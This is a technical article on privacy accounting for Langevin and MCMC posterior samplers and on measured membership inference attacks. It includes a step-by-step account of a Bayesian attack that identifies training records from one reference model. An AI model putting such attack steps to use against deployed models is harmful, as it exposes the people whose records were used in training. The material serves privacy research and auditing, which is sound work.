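If one record can change the gradient only by a limited amount, the noise in each Langevin step makes that step private on its own. The analyst can then add up the privacy loss of all the steps without proving that the sampler converges.

### The cost of one step

Suppose the gradient of log p(x | θ) has length at most L for every record and every θ, and the sampler uses all the records at each step of size h. Replacing one record changes the sum of the gradients by at most 2L. The update multiplies this sum by h/2, so the next state moves by at most hL. The noise has standard deviation √h in every direction. From any current state, the two possible next states are therefore Gaussians of equal width whose centres lie at most L√h standard deviations apart, and the Rényi cost of the step at order α is at most

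$$\frac{\alpha hL^2}{2}$$

Rényi bounds add across steps, so the total privacy loss over T steps is at most αL²Th/2. Th is the simulated time, so taking twice as many steps of half the size leaves the bound unchanged. If a record is removed rather than replaced, the gradient changes by at most L instead of 2L, and the bound is a quarter as large.

The simulated time a sampler needs depends on the width of the posterior. For a Gaussian posterior with variance s², the expected distance to the centre shrinks by a factor of e in time 2s², which is called the relaxation time. After ten relaxation times, the starting distance has shrunk by a factor of about 22,000.

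The hospital's logistic regression has 30 evenly spread features, feature vectors of length at most 1 (so L = 1), a prior standard deviation of 1 and predicted risks near 50%. With 10,000 patients, s² is about 0.012, and a run of ten relaxation times has ε = 2.7 at δ = 10⁻⁶. With 100,000 patients, the posterior is narrower, the run is shorter, and ε is 0.83.

An exact draw from the same model has a worst-case ε of 12.5 at this δ, because one patient may have a feature that nobody else has. On such a dataset, the sampler's run is private because it stops after ten relaxation times of the typical coefficients, long before that feature's coefficient converges.

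### Small batches

SGLD multiplies the gradient from a batch of b out of n records by n/b, so replacing a record in the batch can shift the next state n/b times as far as it would in a full-batch step. This multiplies the step's Rényi divergence by (n/b)², which is 10,000 for batches of 100 from 10,000 records. With L = 1 and h = 0.001, replacing a record shifts a full-batch step by at most 0.03 noise standard deviations, but it can shift a small-batch step by up to 3.2. Each batch has a 1% chance of including the record, so an attacker who watches 100 steps has a 63% chance of seeing at least one that uses it.

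Random selection makes up for this when the steps are small enough, because the attacker does not know which batches contained the record. Altschuler and Talwar (2022), in *Privacy of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent*, use a known bound of 2αq²/σ² on the cost of such a step. Here q = b/n is the chance that the batch contains the record, and σ is the noise standard deviation divided by the largest shift. For SGLD, σ is b/(nL√h), so the batch size cancels and the cost is at most

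$$2\alpha hL^2$$

This is four times the full-batch privacy loss, mostly because the bound is loose. As the steps shrink, the true loss approaches the full-batch loss.

The bound requires q below 1/5, σ of at least 4 and an order that is not too high. With batches of 100 from 10,000 records and L = 1, the step size can be at most 1/160,000, so one relaxation time of the logistic regression takes about 3,800 steps. The operator must also keep the batches secret, because a sampler that goes through the records in a publicly known sequence gets no privacy benefit from sampling the batches.

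### DP-SGLD

Wang and colleagues turned this kind of accounting into an algorithm, DP-SGLD. It needs the gradient bound L and a starting point that does not depend on the data. For a run of K steps, the noise variance at step size h is the larger of two numbers:

$$h\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{128\,K L^2}{\varepsilon^2}\,\log\frac{2.5K}{\delta}\,\log\frac{2}{\delta}\;h^2$$

The first is the sampler's ordinary noise, and the second is the noise the privacy proof requires. The proof bounds the ε of one noisy gradient, divides that bound by n/(2b) to account for the random choice of batch, and combines the steps with a composition theorem, so the total ε grows roughly with √K.

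The noise variance required for privacy shrinks in proportion to h², while the variance of the sampler's ordinary noise shrinks only in proportion to h, so the ordinary noise is enough once the step size h is small. From then on, DP-SGLD is the same as plain SGLD. If the step size falls in proportion to 1/t, the analyst can choose what fraction of the run comes before this switch and collect approximate posterior samples afterwards.

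The large constants make this second phase very short in simulated time. For the logistic regression with 10,000 patients, 10,000 steps, ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, ordinary noise is enough only for h below 2.2 × 10⁻⁹. These steps cover about 0.2% of a relaxation time, so the sampler barely moves from its position at the end of the noisier first phase. Taking more steps does not help, because each must then be smaller. The Rényi calculation allows about 1.5 relaxation times at the same ε with full batches.

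DP-SGLD also multiplies the gradient by h, where Welling and Teh use h/2, without doubling the noise variance. If the update were followed as written, a long run of small steps would converge to a distribution proportional to the square of the posterior density, which is too narrow.

Wang and colleagues suggest avoiding the noisy first phase by using half of ε for one draw from a tempered posterior, then starting SGLD from that draw with small steps. This works only if the analyst can take the first draw almost exactly, a requirement that step counting was meant to avoid.

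### A tighter count, and a doubtful one

Li, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *On Connecting Stochastic Gradient MCMC and Differential Privacy*, replaced the composition theorem with the moments accountant, which tracks exponential averages of the privacy loss much as Rényi accounting does. In the notation used here, their condition for a constant step size is

$$h<\frac{\varepsilon^2}{c^2L^2K\log(1/\delta)}$$

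where c is a constant that they compute numerically. The condition limits the simulated time Kh. As a result, their error bound for averages over a private run contains a term that extra steps cannot reduce.

In their example with 50,000 records, 10,000 steps, L = 1, ε = 0.1 and δ = 10⁻⁵, the step size can start at 0.103 in their units, compared with 1.54 × 10⁻⁶ under Wang and colleagues' condition. They conclude that SGLD with its usual settings is already private.

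However, their ε is too low. If the steps start at 0.103 and shrink as t^(−1/3), as their theorem assumes, the exact Gaussian calculation for a full-batch trajectory gives ε = 0.25 when one record is replaced, which is how they define neighbouring datasets, and 0.12 when one record is removed.

The gap is wider for their neural networks. On the MNIST digits, they report 99.12% accuracy at ε = 0.10, compared with 99.23% without privacy. With their settings, a trajectory exceeds ε = 0.10 after about 20 steps, or about 140 under removal. At 245 images per step, 140 steps process about 34,300 images, little more than half the size of the training set. A network normally needs far more training to reach that accuracy. Their proof covers the whole trajectory, so it cannot support an ε of 0.10 for a fully trained network.

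### Does a clipped sampler still target the posterior?

Neural networks usually have no natural gradient bound, so practitioners clip each record's gradient to a maximum length L. *Differentially Private Bayesian Neural Networks on Accuracy, Privacy and Reliability* (2021) proves that SGLD with clipping is a special case of differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). The analyst can choose the noise level freely in DP-SGD, but in SGLD the step size, batch size and clipping length determine it. *DP-IVON-Gradsq* (2026) points out that SGLD, as a special case of DP-SGD, is sensitive to many of the same settings.

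Clipping makes the privacy accounting valid, but researchers disagree about how it affects the sampling. Li and colleagues argue that it amounts to an adaptive step size and does not affect the rate of convergence. Heller and Fetaya reply that clipping changes the algorithm and that convergence to the posterior is not obvious, so they do not count the result as SGLD.

Heller and Fetaya are right in general. An adaptive step size rescales the whole gradient and adjusts the noise to match, whereas clipping shortens some records' gradients without changing the noise. In the blood-pressure model, suppose the sampler clips each gradient at its value for a reading 15 mmHg from θ. Readings further away then contribute no more to the total gradient than that reading would. The sampler behaves as if the model used the Huber loss, which is quadratic near zero and linear further out, so it targets a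 different posterior. If the readings fit the Gaussian model, the posterior's centre stays in place but its variance is about 46% larger. If the readings are skewed, the centre moves too.

In linear and logistic regression, the clipped gradients are still the gradients of some loss function, so the analyst can write down the sampler's new target distribution. In a neural network, clipped gradients are generally not the gradients of any loss function, and the sampler's long-run distribution has no known formula.

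An exception occurs when the algorithm multiplies every gradient by the same factor. *On the Convergence and Calibration of Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (2021) studies a version of this called global clipping and finds that, under some conditions, it is essentially SGLD with a rescaled learning rate. If the factor is constant and the noise is unchanged, the result is the same as tempering.

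### Releasing only the last state

Adding up the privacy loss from each step covers the release of the whole trajectory. This is the right total if the operator publishes every state, or if an intruder might copy the states during the run. Wang and colleagues present protection against such an intruder as an advantage of DP-SGLD over a single posterior draw. If the operator publishes only the last state and keeps the others secret, the noise added in later steps partly masks what earlier steps revealed.

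The blood-pressure model with 1,600 patients and clipped readings shows how large the difference can be. Start a full-batch sampler with very small steps at a fixed public value and run it for u relaxation times. If replacing a patient moves the posterior's centre by m standard deviations, the Rényi costs are

$$\text{trajectory: }\frac{\alpha m^2}{4}\,u\qquad\qquad\text{last state: }\frac{\alpha m^2}{2}\tanh\frac u2$$

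The hyperbolic tangent rises from zero and levels off at one, where the second privacy loss equals that of an exact draw. The table uses the worst case, m = 0.1, and gives ε at δ = 10⁻⁶. Its last column is a general bound, explained below.

| Relaxation times | Whole trajectory | Last state, exact | Last state, Chourasia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
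| 100 | 4.0 | 0.53 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 14 | 0.53 | 0.75 |

A sampler that starts 30 mmHg away needs about 18 relaxation times to get close enough to the posterior for the total variation argument to add only 10⁻⁶ to δ. By then, the trajectory's ε is 1.6. In this model, ε is about three times as large for a guarantee that does not depend on convergence as for one that does.

### Bounds that level off

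Chourasia, Ye and Shokri (2021), in *Differential Privacy Dynamics of Langevin Diffusion and Noisy Gradient Descent*, proved that the last state's privacy loss levels off for a whole class of models. They assume full batches, small enough steps, a gradient that changes smoothly with θ, and a random Gaussian starting point chosen without the data. The most important assumption is strong convexity, which here means that the log-posterior curves downwards at a rate of at least Λ everywhere. Let S be the most that a substitution can change the summed gradient. For posterior sampling, their bound after simulated time t becomes

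$$\frac{\alpha S^2}{\Lambda}\left(1-e^{-\Lambda t/4}\right)$$

In the proof, two effects oppose each other. The difference between the two datasets' gradients pushes the distributions of the states apart at a limited rate. The noise reduces the difference between the distributions, and reduces it faster when they differ more. Under strong convexity, the two effects come into balance. Chourasia and colleagues also give an example whose privacy loss is within a factor of four of the bound at every step.

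In the blood-pressure model, the bound levels off at 0.01α, twice the exact value. Counting steps gives a lower figure for roughly the first three relaxation times.

For logistic regression, only the prior guarantees any curvature, so Λ is one over the prior variance. With a prior standard deviation of 1, the limit is 4α, or an ε of 19 at δ = 10⁻⁶, regardless of the number of patients. With 10,000 patients, the sum over steps stays below this limit for about 270 relaxation times, much longer than most runs need. According to Altschuler and Talwar, *Differentially Private Learning Needs Hidden State (Or Much Faster Convergence)* (2022) extended the result to random batches.

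Altschuler and Talwar themselves removed the need for strong convexity. Their losses only have to be convex and smooth, with gradients of length at most L, but the sampler must stay inside a convex region of diameter D. Up to a constant factor and for a large range of settings, the Rényi cost of the last state is

$$\alpha L^2\min\Big\{t,\ \frac DL\Big\}$$

The privacy loss stops growing because two runs on neighbouring datasets are at most D apart, however long they have been running. We can therefore bound the total loss by counting only the loss from a final stretch of steps and the loss from using the noise in those steps to hide the distance between the runs. A longer stretch adds more loss from its steps but hides the distance better, and the best length is about D/L. For full batches, working through their proof with Langevin noise gives a limit of 2αLD.

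The matching lower bound uses a dataset in which every record but one has zero gradient. The sampler is then a random walk on a bounded interval, and the remaining record makes it drift toward one end.

For the logistic regression with parameter vectors of length at most 3, D is 6 and the limit is 12α, which guarantees almost nothing. With 10,000 patients, the sum over steps would take about 1,000 relaxation times to reach this limit. The theorem shows that the loss need not grow forever under these assumptions, but in practice it is useful for training with much more noise than posterior sampling uses.

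With Langevin noise, the step size cancels out, so this bound stays finite as the step size goes to zero, contrary to the objection by Bertazzi and colleagues.

### Without convexity

The log-posterior of a neural network has many peaks, so neither result applies. Bertazzi and colleagues use Girsanov's theorem, which gives the ratio of a path's probabilities under two random processes with the same noise but different drift.

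For a whole full-batch trajectory, this gives the same total as adding up the loss at each step, without assuming convexity. The bound for random batches is looser by a factor of (n/b)² because it treats every batch as if it contained the changed record.

Their bound for the last state does not grow with the number of steps. It requires the log-posterior to be the sum of a strongly concave part, such as a Gaussian log-prior, and a data term whose gradient has length at most c. Two runs with the same noise then stay within a fixed distance of each other. The proof adds an extra drift to one run near the end, which steers it to the other run's final position, and Girsanov's theorem gives the privacy cost of the steering. The Rényi bound is αC/4, with

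$$C=c^2\left(\frac{2(M+1)}{\mu-\gamma M^2/2}+1\right)^2$$

where μ is the minimum curvature of the concave part, M limits how fast its gradient changes, and γ is half the step size h.

The constant c bounds the combined gradient of all the records, so it grows with the dataset. For a prior standard deviation of 1 and very small steps, C is 25c². With 10,000 records whose gradients have length up to 1, c can be 10,000, and the Rényi bound is about 600 million times α. To reach ε = 1 at δ = 10⁻⁶, the analyst would have to multiply each log-likelihood by about five millionths, and the data would then have almost no influence. The result proves that privacy loss can have a limit without convexity, but the limit is far too high to protect anyone in an ordinary posterior.

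Later work has mostly varied the assumptions. *Mixing Times and Privacy Analysis for the Projected Langevin Algorithm* (2025) applies the method of Altschuler and Talwar to convex losses with less smooth gradients. For non-convex losses, *Privacy Amplification in Differentially Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Hidden States* (2025) cites papers with apparently opposite conclusions. Judging by their titles, one reports convergent privacy loss without convexity or smoothness, and another reports no gain from hiding the intermediate states. Both can be true because they may concern different loss functions, and because privacy loss may level off at a value too high to be useful.

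### Privacy in the accept-reject step

Metropolis–Hastings samplers propose a random move, then accept or reject it based on the posterior probability of the new state relative to the old one. The accept-or-reject step removes the error that a fixed step size causes in Langevin samplers. If the proposals do not depend on the data, only this step uses the records.

The randomness of that decision does not always hide a record. With a symmetric proposal, the sampler always accepts a move to a state with higher posterior density, so a rejection that is impossible under one dataset may be possible under its neighbour. Bertazzi and colleagues cite two 2019 papers, by Heikkilä and colleagues and by Yıldırım and Ermiş, that add noise to the decision. Yıldırım and Ermiş build on the penalty algorithm, which adds Gaussian noise of variance v to the log acceptance ratio and subtracts v/2 to keep the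 exact posterior as the long-run distribution.

Replacing a record changes the log-ratio by at most 2L times the length r of the proposed move, so each decision adds at most 2αL²r²/v to the privacy loss. In the logistic regression with 10,000 patients, a typical random-walk proposal is about 0.26 long. With v = 1, one decision can add 0.13α, slightly more than the Langevin sampler's loss over ten relaxation times. A random walk in 30 dimensions needs hundreds of such decisions, so under this accounting, exact sampling loses far more privacy than Langevin steps with a small error.

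## Measured attacks on neural networks sampled with Langevin dynamics

For neural networks, the available privacy guarantees are either very weak or require clipping and extra noise, so attacks on trained networks are the main evidence of how much an ordinary Langevin sampler leaks. In 2020, Wu and colleagues published an early comparison of networks trained with SGLD and with ordinary stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

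The experiments used two datasets. German Credit contains 1,000 credit card applications, and a three-layer network was trained on 400 of them to predict good or bad credit. The other contains small image patches of breast tissue, labelled by whether they show a common type of cancer. ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, was trained on about 40,000 patches.

Their attack flags a record as a member if the network's loss on it is below a threshold, using the same threshold for every record. They measured the attack by its area under the curve (AUC), which is 0.5 for guessing. The last column of the table gives the AUC of an even simpler attack, which flags every record that the network classifies correctly. This AUC can be computed directly from the two accuracies.

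| Data | Training | Attack AUC | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | AUC from correctness alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | SGD | 0.677 | 100% | 73.4% | 0.633 |
| German Credit | SGLD | 0.536 | 81.1% | 73.6% | 0.538 |
| German Credit | SGLD, three states averaged | 0.536 | 83.9% | 75.1% | 0.544 |
| German Credit | Dropout | 0.527 | 85.9% | 74.7% | 0.556 |
| Breast tissue | SGD | 0.669 | 99.3% | 82.3% | 0.585 |
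| Breast tissue | SGLD | 0.641 | 97.3% | 81.7% | 0.578 |
| Breast tissue | SGLD, three states averaged | 0.643 | 98.1% | 82.5% | 0.578 |
| Breast tissue | Dropout | 0.662 | 99.4% | 81.8% | 0.588 |

SGLD reduced the attack's performance to close to random guessing on German Credit but barely weakened it on the images. Wu and colleagues conclude that SGLD prevents membership inference to some extent. They report that SGLD also helped against an attack that learns from the outputs of imitation networks, but they give no figures for this.

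### Less overfitting or more privacy?

SGLD also fitted the training data less closely than SGD. On German Credit, the training error was 19% with SGLD and zero with SGD. A loss-based attack has little ability to distinguish training records from unseen ones when the network's losses on both are similar, whatever the cause.

Dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during training, did as well as SGLD on German Credit. The two AUCs, 0.527 and 0.536, differ by less than the sampling error, which is about 0.02 with 400 members and 300 non-members. RMSprop, an optimiser that adds no noise, also lowered the AUC (to 0.589) and fitted the training data less closely than SGD.

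Across the eight training methods that Wu and colleagues tested, the gap between training and test accuracy correlates with the attack's AUC at 0.96 on German Credit and 0.83 on the images. The change in this gap accounts for about two-thirds of the fall in AUC from 0.677 to 0.536 on German Credit, but only a quarter of the smaller fall on the images. The rest may be due to SGD pushing the loss on training records closer to zero, which accuracy does not measure.

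The reduced overfitting is a benefit, and SGLD's noise may well have caused it. But an analyst could reduce overfitting in other ways, so the experiment does not show that sampling from a posterior has any special advantage.

It is also doubtful that the German Credit networks were posterior samples. Training took about 390 steps with a step size of at most 0.001, so the simulated time was at most 0.39. The prior variance was 1, so a weight that only the prior constrains has a relaxation time of 2. Training covered at most a fifth of that time.

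The averaging result has a similar weakness. Wu and colleagues averaged the outputs of the last three states, which were consecutive. The noise moves each weight by about 0.03 per step at most, compared with a prior standard deviation of 1, so the three networks were nearly identical. Averaging widely separated states could have a very different effect.

Like average accuracy, the AUC can be low even when a few people are exposed. This experiment could not have measured the attack at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, because one false positive among its 300 non-members already gives a rate of 0.33%.

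### A bound that is too high to help

Wu and colleagues also derived a bound on leakage. They measure leakage as the increase in a record's probability of membership after the attack, counting a decrease as zero. If the loss on every possible record is at most B, their bound on the expected leakage is

$$\frac B4\big(e^{2B}-1\big)$$

plus terms that shrink over a long run with decreasing steps. When half the candidates are members, leakage cannot exceed 0.5, because a probability cannot rise from 50% to more than 100%. The formula passes 0.5 once B reaches about 0.69.

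When a network with two possible answers misclassifies a record, it gives the true answer a probability of at most one half, so its loss is at least 0.69. Every network in these experiments misclassified at least 16% of the test records, so the bound rules out nothing for any of them. If the lowest probability a network gives to a true answer is 1%, B is 4.6 and the bound is about 11,500.

For a single exact draw, the likelihood comparison used by the optimal test gives a much tighter limit. Both log-probabilities lie between −B and 0, so the log-odds of membership can rise by at most B. Starting from 50%, leakage is then at most 0.17 for B = 0.69 and 0.49 for B = 4.6. This limit never reaches 0.5, but it applies only to exact draws, which a short SGLD run does not provide.

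### Judging each record separately

Sablayrolles and colleagues found that using the same threshold for every record tends to miss unusual members. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for one record and 0.90 for another. Under a common threshold, the first looks more likely to be a member. But if similar networks trained without these records give them 0.97 and 0.30, the second record's probability is much stronger evidence of membership, because training on that record would explain why its probability tripled.

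Stronger attacks estimate what a network would do without the record by training reference models, which are similar networks fitted to other data from the same population. Lassila, Östman and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks*, use K reference models φ₁, …, φ_K and compute

$$\log p(x\mid\theta)-\log\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k=1}^{K}p(x\mid\phi_k)\Big)$$

This is a practical version of Sablayrolles and colleagues' score that replaces the posterior predictive probability with an average over reference models. In the example, the second record's score is log 3, which raises a 50% chance of membership to 75%. The first record's score is only 0.02.

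Lassila and colleagues prove that, at one setting, an existing attack, RMIA, ranks records in the same order. RMIA compares the target record with many others from the population, so it needs far more queries. Carlini and colleagues introduced another leading attack, LiRA, which fits a Gaussian to the reference models' scores for the target record and checks whether the attacked network's score is unusually high.

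Most of the compute in these attacks goes to training the reference models. Training eight takes eight times as much compute as training one, and the strongest versions use dozens or hundreds.

### The Bayesian Membership Inference Attack

*How does Bayesian Sampling help Membership Inference Attacks?*, published at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces an attack that needs only one reference model. The attacker uses Bayesian sampling against an ordinary network trained with SGD, and the network's owner releases no posterior samples.

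The attack has five steps:

1. The attacker trains one reference model on data that does not overlap with the target network's training data.
2. The attacker fits a Gaussian around the reference model's final weights, making it narrow in directions where the loss curves sharply and wide where it is flat. This is a Laplace approximation to the posterior, and the experiments apply it only to the network's last layer.
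3. The attacker draws M settings of the weights from this Gaussian.
4. For the record in question, the attacker computes a score under each draw and under the target network. The score is the network's raw output for the true label minus its highest output for any other label.
5. The attacker calculates how far the target network's score lies above the average of the draws, relative to their spread, and flags the record if the difference is large enough.

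For step 5, let s₀ be the target network's score, s̄ the average over the draws and σ̂ their standard deviation. The test statistic is

$$t=\frac{s_0-\bar s}{\hat\sigma\sqrt{1+1/M}}$$

Suppose 100 draws have an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5, and the target network's score is 6. Then t is about 2.65. Under a Student t-distribution, a non-member would score at least this high about 0.5% of the time, so the attacker would flag the record at a nominal false-positive rate of 1%.

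### Why extra draws help the attacker

A non-member's score varies for two reasons. Networks trained on different datasets differ, which contributes a variance a, and for any one dataset many weight settings are plausible, which contributes a variance b. With K reference models and M draws around each, the variance of s₀ − s̄ is

$$\Big(1+\frac1K\Big)a+\Big(1+\frac1{KM}\Big)b$$

Taking more draws brings the second coefficient closer to one. With a single reference model and a = b, the total variance falls from 4a for one draw to 3a for unlimited draws, so the standard deviation falls by 13%. The attacker can then use a lower threshold at the same false-positive rate and identify more members.

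This argument does not explain why one reference model should beat eight. With eight reference models and one draw from each, the variance is 2.25a when a = b. Unlimited draws around one reference model give a lower variance only if b is more than seven times a. Many draws may also help because they give a steadier estimate of how much each record's score varies, which is hard to estimate from eight networks.

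When the owner releases an actual posterior draw, that draw contributes a term b to the formula. This term protects the person because the attacker cannot remove it by sampling more reference draws. But if the owner publishes N independent draws, the attacker can average their scores, which reduces the term to b/N.

### Results at low false-positive rates

The paper reports the share of training-set members identified at false-positive rates of 0.1% and 1%. CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are image collections, Texas-100 contains hospital records and Purchase-100 contains shopping records. The middle column gives the best result of three existing attacks, each using eight reference models.

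| Data | Common threshold (0.1% / 1%) | Best existing attack, eight reference models (0.1% / 1%) | Bayesian attack, one reference model (0.1% / 1%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.05% / 1.2% | 1.7% / 8.3% | 2.8% / 9.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.11% / 2.9% | 6.2% / 27.4% | 13.1% / 35.8% |
| ImageNet | 0.12% / 1.2% | 4.4% / 13.5% | 4.4% / 13.6% |
| Texas-100 | 0.18% / 1.4% | 2.8% / 10.1% | 3.2% / 11.8% |
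| Purchase-100 | 0.10% / 1.1% | 0.64% / 4.6% | 0.71% / 4.6% |

The Bayesian attack has a large accuracy advantage only on CIFAR-100, but it needs an eighth of the training time on every dataset. When every method uses 64 reference models, a multi-model version of the Bayesian attack identifies 45.6% of CIFAR-100 members at the 1% rate, compared with 43.3% for LiRA. The sampling is therefore most useful to an attacker who cannot train many reference models.

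On CIFAR-10, the attack's true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate depends on the sampler. It is 9.5% with the Laplace approximation, 7.9% with Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network during prediction, and 6.6% with SWAG, which fits a Gaussian to snapshots from an SGD run.

The common-threshold column is the most relevant to the SGLD experiments, because Wu and colleagues used that kind of attack. On CIFAR-100, the common-threshold attack finds 2.9% of members at the 1% rate, while the Bayesian attack finds 35.8% in the same network. So even if a common-threshold attack on an SGLD network finds few members, a better attack might still find many more.

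### The same idea on larger models

*Bayesian Low-Rank Posteriors for Scalable Membership Inference* (Nguyen, Cinà and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to vision-language models, which answer questions about images. Owners often adapt these models to private documents by training a small set of added weights. The attackers adapt one reference model in the same way, fit a SWAG Gaussian to its added weights and draw 15 virtual reference models from it.

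On real business invoices, the attack identified 14.0% of the documents used to adapt the DeepSeek-VL2 model at a 3% false-positive rate, compared with 5.3% for the best existing attack. For another model, Idefics2, it identified 33.0%, compared with 11.3%, even when the attacker had only the document image and had to make up the questions.

An attack with a higher AUC can still identify fewer members at a low false-positive rate. On a validation set for a third model, Qwen2-VL, LiRA with four reference models had an AUC of 0.794, compared with 0.779 for the new attack. But at a 3% false-positive rate, LiRA identified only 22.2% of members, while the new attack identified 31.7%.

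The draws are more useful for ranking records than for setting a threshold that gives the intended false-positive rate. Nguyen and colleagues found that a test designed to flag 3% of non-members flagged 12.7% of them. Widening the Gaussian reduced this to 9%. Draws around one reference model vary too little because they miss the variation between training datasets. The single-model Laplace attack should have the same problem. If the two sources of variance are equal, its nominal 1% test would flag about 9% of non-members.

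### Do Bayesian networks leak more or less?

Galinkin (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Thomas Bayes?*, compared ordinary networks with versions that use Monte Carlo dropout as approximate Bayesian inference. The attack was a classifier trained on the outputs of an imitation network. It was more accurate against the Bayesian version in all four comparisons:

- From 63.9% to 64.7% for a small network on handwritten digits
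- From 62.5% to 73.4% for ResNet-18 on the digits
- From 58.9% to 66.9% for the small network on CIFAR-10
- From 72.1% to 77.2% for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10

Wu and colleagues found the opposite for dropout on German Credit. Galinkin suggests that Bayesian networks are much more confident about records they have seen than about new ones, which helps the attacker. A difference in training may also explain the conflict, because Galinkin stopped training early to prevent overfitting, which would have left less for dropout to remove. This explanation is hard to test without training accuracies. Neither experiment used attacks that judge each record separately, and Galinkin did not test Langevin samplers, so the conflict shows mainly that the label "Bayesian" does not predict how much a network leaks.

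Averaging several networks can increase leakage even when it reduces overfitting. Rezaei, Shafiq and Liu (2021), in *Accuracy-Privacy Trade-off in Deep Ensemble*, trained up to ten networks on the same data from different random starting weights and averaged their predictions. On CIFAR-10, an attack that adjusts for each record's difficulty caught 0.78% of members with one network and 6.56% with ten, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. (The paper prints this rate as 0.1 without a unit, but it must be a percentage, because guessing at a 10% rate would catch 10% of members.)

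The increase comes mainly from agreement between the networks. More of them classify a training record correctly than classify a new record correctly, so averaging their predictions widens the difference in confidence between the two. This happened even in some cases where the ensemble had a smaller gap between training and test accuracy than a single network. That gap is therefore an incomplete measure of leakage, although it tracked the attack's success well in Wu and colleagues' experiments.

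Rezaei and colleagues found a similar trade-off for snapshot ensembles, which average widely spaced states from one training run. Such an ensemble is much closer to an average over a long sampler run than three consecutive SGLD states are.

They also found that reporting the confidence of the most confident network among those that agree with the ensemble's answer is a simple defence. With ten networks, this cut the attack's detection rate from 6.56% to 0.19% without changing the accuracy. It works only if the owner keeps the networks secret, because anyone who downloads the posterior draws can average their predictions and bypass it.

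### Few audits of the samples themselves

A privacy audit attacks outputs from neighbouring datasets and converts the attack's success into a lower bound on ε, as *The Last Iterate Advantage* (2024) explains. The nearest example for SGLD is Heller and Fetaya's test on handwritten digits, which detected a leak only without clipping. No audit from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used attacks fitted to individual records to test released SGLD states or other MCMC output from a neural network.

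Recent work that combines Bayesian methods with auditing mostly uses posterior sampling to perform the audit. Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues (2025), in *MCMC for Bayesian estimation of Differential Privacy from Membership Inference Attacks*, run MCMC on the error counts of several attacks to estimate ε and the strength of the attacks together. They estimate both because an auditor who assumes that a weak attack is the best possible will overestimate the model's privacy. *Bayesian Membership Privacy for Graph Neural Networks* (2026) similarly uses posterior sampling to estimate privacy parameters for networks that learn from linked records.

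Research on private Bayesian neural networks tends to rely on the calculated privacy guarantee. For example, the evaluation in *DP-IVON-Gradsq* covers accuracy, calibration and the accounted ε but includes no attack.

Audits of differentially private SGD are closely related, since SGLD with clipping is a special case of that algorithm. According to *It's Our Loss* (2024), most audits of the final state found less leakage than the theory allows, although one came close to the theoretical limit. Private SGD generally uses far more noise than posterior sampling, so these results cannot be applied to ordinary SGLD.

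### The missing test

For the missing audit, an auditor would take one dataset and one target record, train thousands of SGLD networks with the record and thousands without it, and keep only the final state of each network. The attack would use a score fitted to that record. Yıldırım and colleagues point out that this leave-one-out design is the one that corresponds directly to differential privacy.

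To show with 95% confidence that an attack's false-positive rate is below 0.1%, the auditor needs to test it on about 3,000 networks trained without the record and get no false alarms. Training that many large image classifiers would take a lot of computation, but a network like the one for German Credit takes only a few hundred small steps to train.

Two controls would separate the possible causes of a leak. The first is a set of ordinary SGD networks stopped at the same training accuracy as the SGLD networks. If both sets leak equally, the benefit of SGLD comes from fitting the data less closely. The second is a model small enough for exact or nearly exact posterior sampling, such as logistic regression. Comparing those samples with SGLD states saved at several points in the run would show how much of the leak comes from stopping SGLD early.

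The auditor should also use the released parameters directly, because an attacker may learn more from an unfinished run's gradients or position in parameter space than from its loss on the target record. Repeating the test on both typical and unusual records would show whether a few people are easy to identify even if the attack does poorly on average.
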